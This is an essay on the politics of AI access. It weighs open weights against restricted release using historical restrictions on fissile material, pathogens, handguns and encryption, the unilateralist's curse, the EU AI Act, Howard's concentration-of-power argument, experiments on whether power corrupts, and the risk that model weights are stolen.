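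1. A large and diverse group finds errors and opportunities that a small group of similar experts misses.
2. People find the errors in AI systems, and good uses for them, mainly by using and examining them.
3. Broad access therefore leads people to find more errors and better uses (from 1 and 2).
4. A democracy has reason to want AI systems with fewer errors and better uses, and so has reason to support broad access (from 3).

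Konwinski applies this argument to science. He writes that safety is "error correction", and that medicine, aviation and engineering advanced because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. Today, he says, the universities that produced many of the breakthroughs behind AI can hardly get access to state-of-the-art systems. OpenAI provides a small example of insiders misjudging a risk. It was nervous about publishing the weights of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which Altman now calls "a misplaced worry". Wide use showed that the fear was exaggerated, but if it had been correct, publication would have shown this only by causing harm.

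One reply is that finding errors requires many kinds of critics but not access for everyone. Landemore recommends choosing members by lot when a deliberating group has to be small, because a random sample preserves diversity. A developer or regulator could choose testers the same way. Konwinski wants a research commons that gives researchers across many institutions frontier-scale computing and access to the best models, but he does not ask for openness at all costs.

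A well-chosen sample of users can find common faults, but rare ones appear only in wide use. If each user independently has a probability *p* of running into a certain fault, the chance that at least one of *n* users finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 5,000 testers, that chance is over 99 per cent for a fault that one user in a thousand meets, but about 0.5 per cent for a fault that one in a million meets. It takes five million users to raise the chance of finding the rarer fault above 99 per cent.

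Defenders of broad access also answer that whoever chooses the critics may choose badly. A developer has an incentive to pick friendly ones, and even an honest regulator cannot know in advance who will notice the important fault. This is a good reason to take the choice away from the developer, but a weaker reason to admit everyone, because some people who find a fault will exploit it without reporting it. The case for admitting everyone is stronger for finding good uses than for finding faults. Nurses and farmers know of problems that no panel would think of, and people who lack that knowledge cannot discover uses for a tool on their behalf.

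Broad access can also reduce the diversity on which the argument depends. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, another of Landemore's sources, if 1,001 people each have a 55 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and judge independently, the majority is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If they all adopt the answer of the same model, and it is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is also right only 55 per cent of the time. Mushkani and colleagues have a related worry that centralised AI may homogenise culture and narrow the range of discourse. The many-minds argument therefore requires a variety of models as well as many users, and a single hosted service would not provide that variety.

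Open weights help here because people can adapt them in different directions and examine them more closely than a hosted service allows. Some research requires more than the weights, since a scientist tracing an error to its source may also need the training data and code. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* calls for fully open-source models for this and other reasons of interest to science and society. But errors are easier to repair in a hosted model, because the developer can correct a reported fault for every user at once, whereas copies of open weights keep the fault until each owner replaces them. Overall, the argument supports hosted access for people looking for new uses, deep access for vetted independent critics of frontier models, and open weights for models whose faults would do little harm if some owners never fixed them.

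## When a democracy may restrict a dangerous capability

Equal respect, freedom from domination and political equality all give democracies reasons to share powerful tools. But democracies also forbid private citizens to own some things, and few people think this makes them less democratic. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues give the example of the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a toy kit for measuring radioactivity that American parents could buy for their children in the 1950s. The kit contained uranium. In the technology industry's sense of the word, it "democratised" uranium, and 3-D printers have since democratised guns. Acosta-Navas and colleagues conclude that giving everyone access to something is not always good.

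The example refutes the claim that democracy always requires access, but it does not show when a democracy may refuse access. The kit could not have helped anyone build a bomb. American rules still let private individuals keep unrefined uranium ore if they do not process it. The law is much stricter about plutonium and enriched uranium, which can fuel a weapon.

### Four restricted technologies

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the United States government the only lawful owner of fissile material. Congress let companies use it under licence from 1954 and own it from 1964. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now grants the licences, and people affected by a decision can ask for a hearing and then go to court. This restriction is easy to defend because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about six kilograms of plutonium, and a private citizen has almost no innocent use for any. It also helps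 that nobody can make plutonium at home. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, repeats philosophers' point that if nuclear weapons had been easy to make, governments would have found it far harder to control them by ethically acceptable means. They might, for instance, have had to search people's homes routinely.

Researchers need dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines and treatments. In 1995 an American microbiologist with links to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by post. Possessing them was legal, so prosecutors could charge him only with fraud. Congress regulated transfers the following year. In 2002, after anthrax letters had killed five people, it also required everyone who holds a listed pathogen to register. The health and agriculture departments publish the list and must review it every two years, and the FBI checks anyone who wants access.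 These rules allow research to continue, and anyone can see which pathogens they cover. But federal law also denies access to nationals of countries that the United States calls sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran, unless they are permanent residents, so even a careful virologist can be ineligible because of her nationality.

Democracies have reached opposite decisions on firearms. After a gunman killed sixteen children and their teacher at Dunblane in Scotland in 1996, Parliament banned almost all private handguns. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 2008 that the Constitution protects a right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence. One gun can do much less damage than a pathogen, and many owners believe that it protects them, so reasonable people disagree about whether a ban's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They can agree more easily about how officials should treat applicants.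 Until 2022, New York could refuse a licence to carry a handgun unless the applicant showed "proper cause", meaning a special need for protection. The Supreme Court struck the rule down, mainly on historical grounds, and contrasted it with the laws of states that license anyone who meets definite criteria.

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. In the 1990s the United States allowed its use at home but controlled exports of strong encryption, at first as munitions. Officials feared that it would hide the communications of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers from American intelligence. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised. The department said he needed one even for his academic paper, and dropped its claim about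 the paper only after he sued.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges on a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that source code, the text of a program as people write and read it, can express scientific ideas much as equations do, and that the export licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publishing it. They objected to the unlimited discretion of officials, who could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests", but did not deny that the government had an interest in reading foreign messages. Officials had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied if they referred the application to the President. An applicant could appeal within the department, with no fixed deadline, but could not go to court.

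The rules were also badly suited to their purpose. An exporter could freely send abroad a book containing encryption code, but needed a licence to send the same code on a floppy disk. Other software was exempt if foreigners could already get it elsewhere, but encryption software was not. The rules also did not cover one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short string from which nobody can recover the original. Bernstein had written Snuffle partly to expose this gap, and he showed that a programmer could easily build an encryption system around such a function.

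Bernstein's victory did not last. In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). According to the Clearinghouse's history of the litigation, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 a judge held that Bernstein had no standing to challenge the new ones. The opinion therefore binds no court, though judges and lawyers still cite its reasoning.

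### Conditions for a legitimate restriction

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the best-known test for such cases. His harm principle permits society to coerce an adult only "to prevent harm to others", never merely for that adult's own good, and a definite risk of harm is enough. Mill applied the principle to poisons, a dangerous technology of his time. He thought the state could ban them outright if people used them only for murder. But poisons also had innocent uses, so he preferred a register in which the seller would record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale because this would make poisons expensive for honest buyers and sometimes impossible to get.

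Mill's register resembles hosted access to AI with an identity check, and the doctor's certificate resembles vetted access. His preference for the register makes sense for arsenic but not for plutonium, for the same reason that punishing misuse afterwards is enough for kitchen knives but not for weapons of mass killing. The harm principle can therefore justify strict vetting when the possible harm is large enough, but Mill's example is a reason not to require vetting where a record would do.

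The harm principle leaves open who should judge whether a risk is large enough. Rawls's answer, in *Political Liberalism*, is that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse as free and equal people. On the most basic questions, officials should also justify their decisions with public reasons, meaning reasons that citizens of different religions and philosophies could accept. That a piece of software helps people make nerve gas is a public reason to restrict it, but that it insults God is not. Refusing to explain a restriction doesn't meet this standard either, although a government may sometimes have to show the details of a threat to judges in private.

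Rawls also wanted public arguments to rely on common sense and uncontroversial science. That standard is easy to meet for plutonium but hard for AI, because experts disagree about how much a given model would help someone make a weapon. A legislature that had to wait for agreement could not take precautions against new dangers. A more practical standard would let it act on disputed evidence, as long as it publishes the evidence and the main objections and sets a date to review its decision.

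Together, Mill, Rawls and the four cases suggest five conditions for a restriction. The capability must threaten serious harm to others. The restriction must be necessary, meaning that it would reduce the danger and no milder measure would work as well. A legislature, or a body acting under published law, must make the decision in public, and people must be able to challenge it in court. The same criteria must apply to everyone, including large companies and friends of the government. And a later majority must be able to repeal the restriction. The four technologies meet these conditions to very different degrees.

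| Technology | Serious harm to others | Necessity | Lawful public decision | Equal application | Possibility of repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | One weapon can destroy a city centre | Strong, because the material is scarce and has few private uses | Yes | Mostly | Congress relaxed the rules in 1954 and 1964 |
| Dangerous pathogens | An outbreak can spread far beyond its source | Strong, since registered laboratories can continue their research | Yes | Partly, because nationality can exclude a person | Officials review the list every two years |
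| Handguns | An attacker can kill many people, though far fewer than with a pathogen | Disputed, because owners also use guns for self-defence | Yes, in both Britain and the United States | Doubtful where officials could demand a special need | Parliament can lift its ban |
| Encryption exports in the 1990s | Indirect, by hiding the messages of dangerous people | Weak, since foreigners could find similar software elsewhere | Weak, because applicants could not go to court | Weak, because officials had no definite criteria | The government loosened the rules in 2000 |

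Defenders of open AI cite encryption more often than any other case. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* argues that Washington repeatedly responds to misuse by treating the technology itself as the threat and trying to ban it too early. It recommends that regulators pursue "conduct, not code". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also thinks the greater risk is that restrictions would harm innovation and liberty. These arguments are strong against a plan to ban all open weights, because a ban would end many harmless uses to prevent a few harmful ones. Many companies depend on open models, and in a survey of founders that the start-up investor Y Combinator cited in July 2026, nearly half of respondents used them in their products.

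The argument for open access to encryption applies only to some capabilities. Encryption protects its user and at worst conceals a crime, whereas a model that designs a pathogen would help someone commit one. Democracies restrict who can buy plutonium instead of relying only on laws against murder. Whether AI is more like encryption or plutonium depends on what a particular model can do, so there is reason to test each model separately instead of passing one rule for all open-weight models.

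Restrictions should also apply equally. The Atlantic Council was responding to proposals that would bar Americans from using Chinese open models. Such a ban would cover harmless Chinese models but not dangerous American ones. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* recounts that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, denied wanting to ban open weights and supported the more even-handed rule of mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. An expensive test would still burden a small laboratory more than Anthropic, so a government that requires testing should consider paying for some of it.

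In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted access to two of Anthropic's models through a letter it never published, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Such a decision could be wise and still fail the condition that it be lawful and public, because people cannot contest reasons they have never seen.

### Majorities that restrict unjustly

A restriction can be unjust even if a majority votes for it. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, whose residents vote on everything anyone wants to build. The Muslims offer to buy land for a mosque, but they will probably lose the vote because most of the town believes the mosque would lead people to hell. Masley calls this "homogenizing" democracy, in which a majority imposes its own idea of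 the good life. He contrasts it with "pluralist" democracy, which gives people control over their government without letting them force one another to live alike.

He sees the same impulse in the debate about AI. He thinks it would be obviously wrong to ban a product because half of people hate it, if a quarter like it and the rest do not care. He also complains that critics of data centres say "no one is asking for these", although about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily.

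Mill considered a similar case, a mainly Muslim country that bans pork. The majority might sincerely find pork disgusting, but Mill held that the public has no business interfering with people's personal tastes. The harm principle therefore protects the mosque and the chatbot for the same reason. Masley agrees that it does not protect a private nuclear weapon. He writes that people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours have one, and that they may demand action if technology is heading towards powerful weapons that anyone can easily get.

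The objection therefore limits what a vote can justify, without ruling out restrictions. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues were too quick to say that limiting access is the democratic option whenever a democratic process would choose it. A majority that bans a model for giving advice about contraception wrongs the minority, even though it has followed a democratic procedure.

It is harder to stop a majority from calling its dislikes harms. Masley thinks this has happened with data centres. He argues that they burden their neighbours no more than other industries do, and that many of the frightening stories about them do not hold up when checked. A government could similarly claim that a model harms democracy because it helps people criticise the government effectively. Independent courts can demand evidence, but judges share many of their society's prejudices, and some will accept weak evidence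 in national security cases. It is therefore safer to restrict specific capabilities that threaten physical harm, such as designing pathogens, than to let officials restrict whatever they consider socially harmful.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

If publishing weights is speech, as publishing a newspaper is, restricting it needs much stronger justification. *Bernstein* seems to support the comparison, but the judges ruled only on source code and expressed no opinion about object code, the machine-readable form that a computer translates a program into before running it.

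Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights fall on the unprotected side of this line. Programmers use source code to explain methods to each other, but even a skilled engineer cannot read billions of weights and say what they mean. Weights are mainly used to make a computer run the model. Rozenshtein rejects the argument that publishing weights communicates something because people can learn about a model by studying them. He uses an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, in which handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make padlocks speech. If it did, robbing a bank would also be protected as a way of teaching bank robbery.

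Kerr's example shows that being informative is not enough to make something speech. But weights are closer to speech than a padlock is, because people use the model to write and to find information. Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights could violate users' rights, just as banning a video game would violate players' rights even though the game's object code is not speech. But he argues that most people use models through a hosted service and do not need the weights. That is a fair answer for most Americans, but not for Gladstein's dissident, who needs a model that no company or government can watch her use.

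Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. The *Bernstein* judges took their list of protections from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed period, the courts must review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court and bear the burden of proof. These safeguards would be worth having even if weights are not speech, since a licensing office with no deadline could suppress a model by never answering the application. The burden of proof is the hardest safeguard to apply to weights. A government can show a judge the film it wants to ban, but it may not be able to prove what a model would help people do until somebody has done it.

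### The legitimacy of releasing

The decision to release a technology must also be legitimate. An unelected company can make that decision for everyone, including people who never use the technology, as happened with Stable Diffusion.

1. Nobody may impose a serious risk on other people unless those people consent or someone with the right to decide for them gives permission.
2. Publishing the weights of a model with a dangerous capability imposes a serious risk on people around the world.
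3. Most of those people have not consented, and nobody with the right to decide for them has given permission.
4. The developer therefore may not publish the weights.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains that releasing a model's weights is riskier than offering the model as a hosted service, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards and train the model further to make it more dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a comparison of policies in several jurisdictions, finds that the same problems remain and that developers still have no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model.

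Premise 1 looks too strict as a general rule. Drivers put pedestrians at risk every day without asking them. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people have no complaint about risks they impose on each other in roughly equal measure, as drivers do, but do when someone exposes them to much more risk than they impose in return. An AI company whose model could help someone engineer a pandemic exposes a farmer in Kenya to far more risk than the farmer imposes on the company. Legislatures also set the rules for driving, and few have done so for dangerous models.

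A developer can argue that people in a free society may do whatever the law does not forbid, so the absence of a law amounts to permission. This argument is reasonable when a legislature has had years to consider a risk, but much less convincing when the capability appeared last month and only the developer knows about it.

The developer can also point out that withholding a model puts people at risk, including patients who might have benefited from research with it. These losses are real, but a government or developer that withholds a model this year can publish it next year, whereas nobody can withdraw published weights. A release therefore takes the decision away from the present majority and every later one. Restrictions can also last too long. Congress took eighteen years to let private companies own fissile material, and companies that profit from a restriction will lobby to keep it.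 But a later government can still overcome that lobbying and lift the restriction.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers' good intentions are not enough to make dangerous releases rare, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that several people can each take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them care only about the common good, but each may misjudge the effects. If each acts alone, the most optimistic person determines whether the step is taken, and the most optimistic estimate is usually too high. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

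If *N* people independently judge whether to take a harmful step, and each has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it to be good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The same formula gives the chance that some user finds a rare fault. Suppose ten developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if anyone published it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging its release safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them publishes. With twenty developers who are just as careful, the chance rises to 88 per cent.

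A veto has the opposite fault, because it can block a useful model. Suppose the model would do more good than harm, and each of the ten has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If any one of them can block the release, there is a 65 per cent chance that it will be blocked. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and they mention the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five countries can block a resolution. The following table compares four ways of deciding, assuming ten independent judges who are each wrong 10 per cent of the time in either direction.

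| Who decides | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of withholding a beneficial model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten may release | 65% | Almost zero |
| One of the ten decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| Release needs six votes of ten | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| Any one of the ten may veto | Almost zero | 65% |

Voting does very well here because, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, the judges' errors are independent. If all ten instead rely on one safety test that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, they will release the harmful model 10 per cent of the time, whether they vote or each decide alone. AI developers read the same research and use many of the same tests, so their errors are probably partly related. The chance of a mistaken release in the example would then be between 10 and 65 per cent if each decides alone.

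Developers who cannot hold a vote can still allow for the curse by being more cautious. In one version of the model, the true value of a step and the error in each person's estimate both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act whenever the estimate is above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each person should wait for an estimate above 0.54 if two people could act, and above 1 if four could. If several rivals have decided against a release, a developer considering it should take their restraint as evidence that it has overlooked something. The restraint is evidence of this only if it reflects the rivals' judgement about safety. A company that sells access to a closed model has a commercial reason not to publish the weights, so outsiders can learn little about the danger from its decision.

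The broader remedy, which Bostrom and colleagues call the principle of conformity, is for each person to become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. The drawback is that this could also discourage valuable acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Many scientific and political advances also began with somebody who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others, such as Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 to hunt them. They also suggest that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included people without access to the papers.

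Bostrom and colleagues' second reply raises the question of who should have a vote, which matters more for democracy than the arithmetic does. They mostly discuss votes among those able to act, but they recognise the problem. If two of three capable actors favour a step and almost all of the millions it affects oppose it, a vote among the three seems unfair. The group may also be biased, because people who thought the technology too dangerous may never have developed it. A committee of AI companies would have both defects. It would probably make fewer mistakes than companies acting separately, but it would have no more right to decide for everyone else.

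The publication of the hydrogen bomb's design shows how hard it can be to say who the unelected elite is. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how the bomb functioned and published the design. They argued that secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. That was a fair democratic complaint, but the staff, also unelected, then decided for everyone such a bomb might kill that the benefit to public debate outweighed the danger of helping more countries build one. They could have argued about nuclear policy at length without printing the design.

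National laws can prevent the unilateralist's curse within a country, but not between countries. If each government decides for itself whether developers may publish a dangerous model, the most permissive government decides for the world. An international agreement is the obvious remedy, but if it needs everyone's consent, each country has a veto. Scientists have occasionally coordinated without a treaty. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February. But the microbiologists were a fairly small profession with little money at stake, which is no longer true of AI developers.

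### What voters and legislators have chosen

Opinion surveys suggest that restrictions on AI can have public support. In April and May 2025, Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy foundation, surveyed more than 3,000 adults from a panel that represents the American population. Given a choice between two policies, 80 per cent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 per cent said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

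The result is so lopsided that small changes in wording would probably not reverse it. But the question combined safety with data security and did not mention open weights or who should have access. Someone could want strict rules on how companies use personal data and still want everyone to be able to download a model. The survey therefore shows support for rules, but provides little evidence of whether people want vetted access or a ban on publishing weights.

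The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. As Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes, the Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some of these duties. Under Article 53, they need not prepare the technical documentation that other providers must keep for regulators and for companies that build on their models. They must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

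The exemption ends when a model carries "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the provider may argue otherwise. The provider must then reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. These duties are the same for open and closed models. The Act does not forbid publishing the weights of such a model, but whoever publishes them must first deal with the risks.

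The Act meets most of the conditions for a legitimate restriction. Elected legislators passed it in public, it treats open and closed models alike, providers can challenge decisions in court, and the European Commission can change the threshold as technology develops. Its weak point is the use of computing power to identify dangerous models. Kembery cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. A future model below the threshold could therefore have abilities that once required a much larger model. The Commission can still designate such a model as systemic, but only after identifying it.

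The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall cannot remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that American export controls face the same limit and can work only at particular chokepoints. A legislature that wants to decide whether an open model should be available therefore has to do so before the model is released.

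## How restricting access can put a capability in the wrong hands

A restriction can be lawful, public and open to challenge in court and still leave a dangerous capability with dangerous people. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper by researchers, many with ties to OpenAI or Google, proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly a licence to develop them. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, raised this objection to the proposal in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), arguing that such rules could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society.

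### Howard's argument

Howard does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If AI becomes extremely powerful, whoever holds a full model has far more power than people who can only use a restricted service.
2. Restricting access leaves full models with those rich enough to build them, those authorised to hold them and those willing to steal them.
3. Some of these people are bad actors or will become bad actors.
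4. Everyone else has only the restricted service, and so cannot resist a bad actor who holds a full model (from 1).
5. Restricting access therefore gives some bad actors a power that the public cannot resist (from 2, 3 and 4).

In support of premise 1, Howard points out that people who have a model's weights can retrain it, study how it works and use it without limits, including to build its successor. Users of a hosted service see only what he calls "a small window into the full model". He adds that nobody can make a general-purpose tool, such as a pen or a computer, that is impossible to misuse. A regulator who insists on safe models will therefore have to deny the public access to the models themselves.

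Howard's argument depends on AI becoming very powerful. If it doesn't, he thinks licensing would at worst be unnecessary and give some companies an undeserved advantage, which society could tolerate. But open release would also be most dangerous if AI became very powerful. Someone who dismisses the safety case for restrictions because they think AI will never be that powerful cannot also rely on his argument.

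As for premise 2, Howard noted that GPT-4 may have cost around $100 million to train, which hundreds of companies and most governments could afford. He also expected volunteers to train models by linking their gaming computers over the internet, so enforcing a ban would require surveillance of personal computers. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by someone who works on AI safety, points out that so far AI systems have instead been getting bigger, and so have the data centres they need. Inspectors can find a giant data centre more easily than a network of volunteers, so a ban would need less surveillance than Howard feared. But fewer organisations can afford to compete, which makes his worry about concentration more serious.

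His remarks on theft are in some tension with the rest of his argument. He imagines stolen weights spreading among friends and through dark web sites. If that happened, many people would have the model and no small group could use it to dominate the others, though law-abiding people would be at a disadvantage. If theft were almost impossible, thieves would pose little threat. The argument works best between these extremes, when only a few capable and ruthless organisations steal the model and keep it to themselves.

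Premise 4 also leaves out the other holders. Ordinary citizens have no plutonium, but their governments can act against someone who steals it. If a criminal gang stole a full model, the police and several companies might have equally good models. The public would be helpless only if the bad holders outmatched the good ones, or if the holders who ought to protect the public were themselves the bad actors. How likely that is depends on how a bad actor comes to hold the model.

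### Holders who are malicious from the start

In the simplest case, someone who already intends to misuse a powerful model builds one or gets permission to hold one. This is most likely to be a government, because many governments can afford a model and no foreign licensing office can refuse them. Restrictions in the United States may keep a model from a terrorist group, but they will not stop a rich dictatorship from training its own.

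Malice is harder to identify in a company. Six weeks before his essay on licensing, Howard and two colleagues argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) that any harm a rogue AI might do is far more likely to come sooner, from a "rogue human" with AI's help. They were suspicious of industry leaders who warned of extinction while proposing regulations that would strengthen their own position. They wrote that these leaders want to profit from bringing fire and also be trusted as the firefighters.

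This is a good reason to check what the companies propose, but a company can be right that a rule is necessary even if it profits from it. The essay also doesn't clearly favour open release. Lazar and his co-authors wanted to ask whether there is "a democratic majority for creating such systems at all", and a developer who publishes a model's weights makes that decision without consulting anyone.

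### Whether power corrupts

A holder may also start with good intentions and lose them. Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt is hard to test by watching powerful people, because corrupt people may be more likely to seek power. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving power to people at random.

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, a 2015 paper by Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, describes a game played for real money by 478 business students in Switzerland. The researchers randomly appointed 162 of them as leaders, each with one or three anonymous followers in the same room. Each leader decided once how much everyone in the group would be paid. By default the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points to add 20 to each follower's payment, or take an extra 50 points at a total cost to the followers of 60.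 Some leaders could also take an extra 150 points at a total cost to the followers of 180. The researchers counted both selfish options as corrupt because they enriched the leader and left the group with less in total.

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later used the same payments with students at another European university. They analysed the choices of 149 leaders, who answered questions about moral dilemmas before dividing the money. The results of the two experiments differ considerably.

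| Leader's situation | Predicted chance of a selfish choice (Bendahan and colleagues) | Share who chose selfishly (Giurge and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

In the first experiment, having more followers and having more options each made leaders more selfish. The second experiment replicated only the effect of more options. Giurge and colleagues found that leaders with three followers relied less on moral principles in the dilemmas, but in their main analysis the number of followers had no significant effect on what leaders did with the money.

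Even the half that survived may have a less dramatic explanation. Adding the fourth option makes two of four choices selfish instead of one of three, so someone choosing at random would behave "corruptly" 50 per cent of the time rather than 33 per cent. It also triples the largest possible gain. The result on the number of followers has a similar weakness, because when a leader takes 50 points, a single follower loses 60 but three followers lose only 20 each, which may feel less cruel. The experiments therefore show that people with greater opportunities to enrich themselves often take them, but not clearly that power changes a person's character.

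Bendahan and colleagues came closer to testing for a change of character in a second experiment, with 240 students. They first asked participants what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 per cent chose the selfish option. They told the leaders this result, then had them make fifteen decisions in three stages. Seventy-two randomly chosen leaders got more followers in the second stage and a more selfish option in the third. Leaders who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but this did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone.

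The hormonal finding deserves caution. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* describes a study of 1,002 young adults, which found no evidence linking either hormone to how they played several economic games. The study measured testosterone over three months and did not give some players more power than others, so it casts doubt on the hormone's general importance without directly contradicting Bendahan's result.

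A government or company with a powerful model would face much greater temptations than students dividing a few dollars. One detail from Giurge and colleagues may still be relevant. They had excluded 14 leaders whose groups were too small for anonymity. When they put these leaders back, the effect of extra options was no longer statistically significant, and they suggested that leaders who can identify their followers may treat them better. Fourteen people are too few to establish this, but if it is true, the people affected by a widely used AI model may be treated worse, because its holder will never meet most of them.

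Random appointment also removes the other half of the problem, which is that power attracts people who want it. Howard predicts that people who fail to get a model will seek senior positions in the companies that have one, or in the government departments that decide who may have one. He expects organisations founded with good intentions to end up run by people who are expert at chasing profits. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which may make profits for investors, although the original non-profit still controls it. People who trusted OpenAI in 2015 because it had no shareholders have lost that reason to trust it, though the change does not show that anyone there became corrupt.

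### Control that a later holder inherits

Power can also pass to a bad actor without corrupting anyone. Before the Second World War, Dutch towns kept registers for ordinary administration that recorded each resident's religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used the registers to find Jews, and they murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the country. Historians count the registers among several reasons why so few survived. The officials who compiled them were mostly trustworthy, but that didn't protect anyone once the occupiers controlled the files.

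Something similar could happen to an AI company. Investors can sell it, its board can dismiss the chief executive, and a government can take it over. A licensing office can also pass from a careful government to one that wants to punish its opponents. That government would inherit the power to decide who may build a model, and possibly records of what people had asked approved models.

*All Watched Over* argues that the United States has thrived because of its checks and balances, not because all its presidents were saints or geniuses. It concludes that no single party should have a monopoly on intelligence, not even a company that cares about safety or an AI with good values. The paper accepts that the dangers of AI are real, but notes that there were also real Soviet spies in Senator McCarthy's time, and that Americans later decided the loss of freedom had not been worth it.

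A defender of restrictions can answer that good successors inherit control too, and can lift an unjust restriction. A bad government would also get the model under open release, along with everybody else, but inheriting a restriction gives it control over other people's access. It could close the accounts of opposition parties, read journalists' conversations or order the developer to change the model's answers.

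Legislators can reduce this danger by writing a law that makes the licensing power expire unless parliament renews it, forbids the government to see users' conversations without a court order, and gives the power to revoke licences to a body that ministers cannot dismiss. A later government may still ignore these rules. Howard also doubts that companies will give up a profitable arrangement easily. He cites leaded petrol, whose inventor knew about lead poisoning from his own illness. Safer replacements came only after legislators acted against the industry, which made enormous profits from leaded petrol.

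### Theft and insiders

A model is a computer file, so a thief could copy it. The weights of Kimi K3, at about 1,400 gigabytes, would fit on a portable drive. Like anyone with open weights, the thief would not be subject to the developer's monitoring and refusals.

In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report lists 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights, including bribing staff and exploiting software flaws. It also describes five levels of security, from the lowest, which should stop amateurs, to the highest, which should stop the most determined operations of the most capable states. It concludes that reaching the highest level would take much more investment over several years.

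The losses that have become public often involved people the owner had given access. LLaMA leaked within a week of being shared with approved users. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an old model. Linwei Ding had passed Google's checks when it hired him as an engineer. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems for China's benefit.

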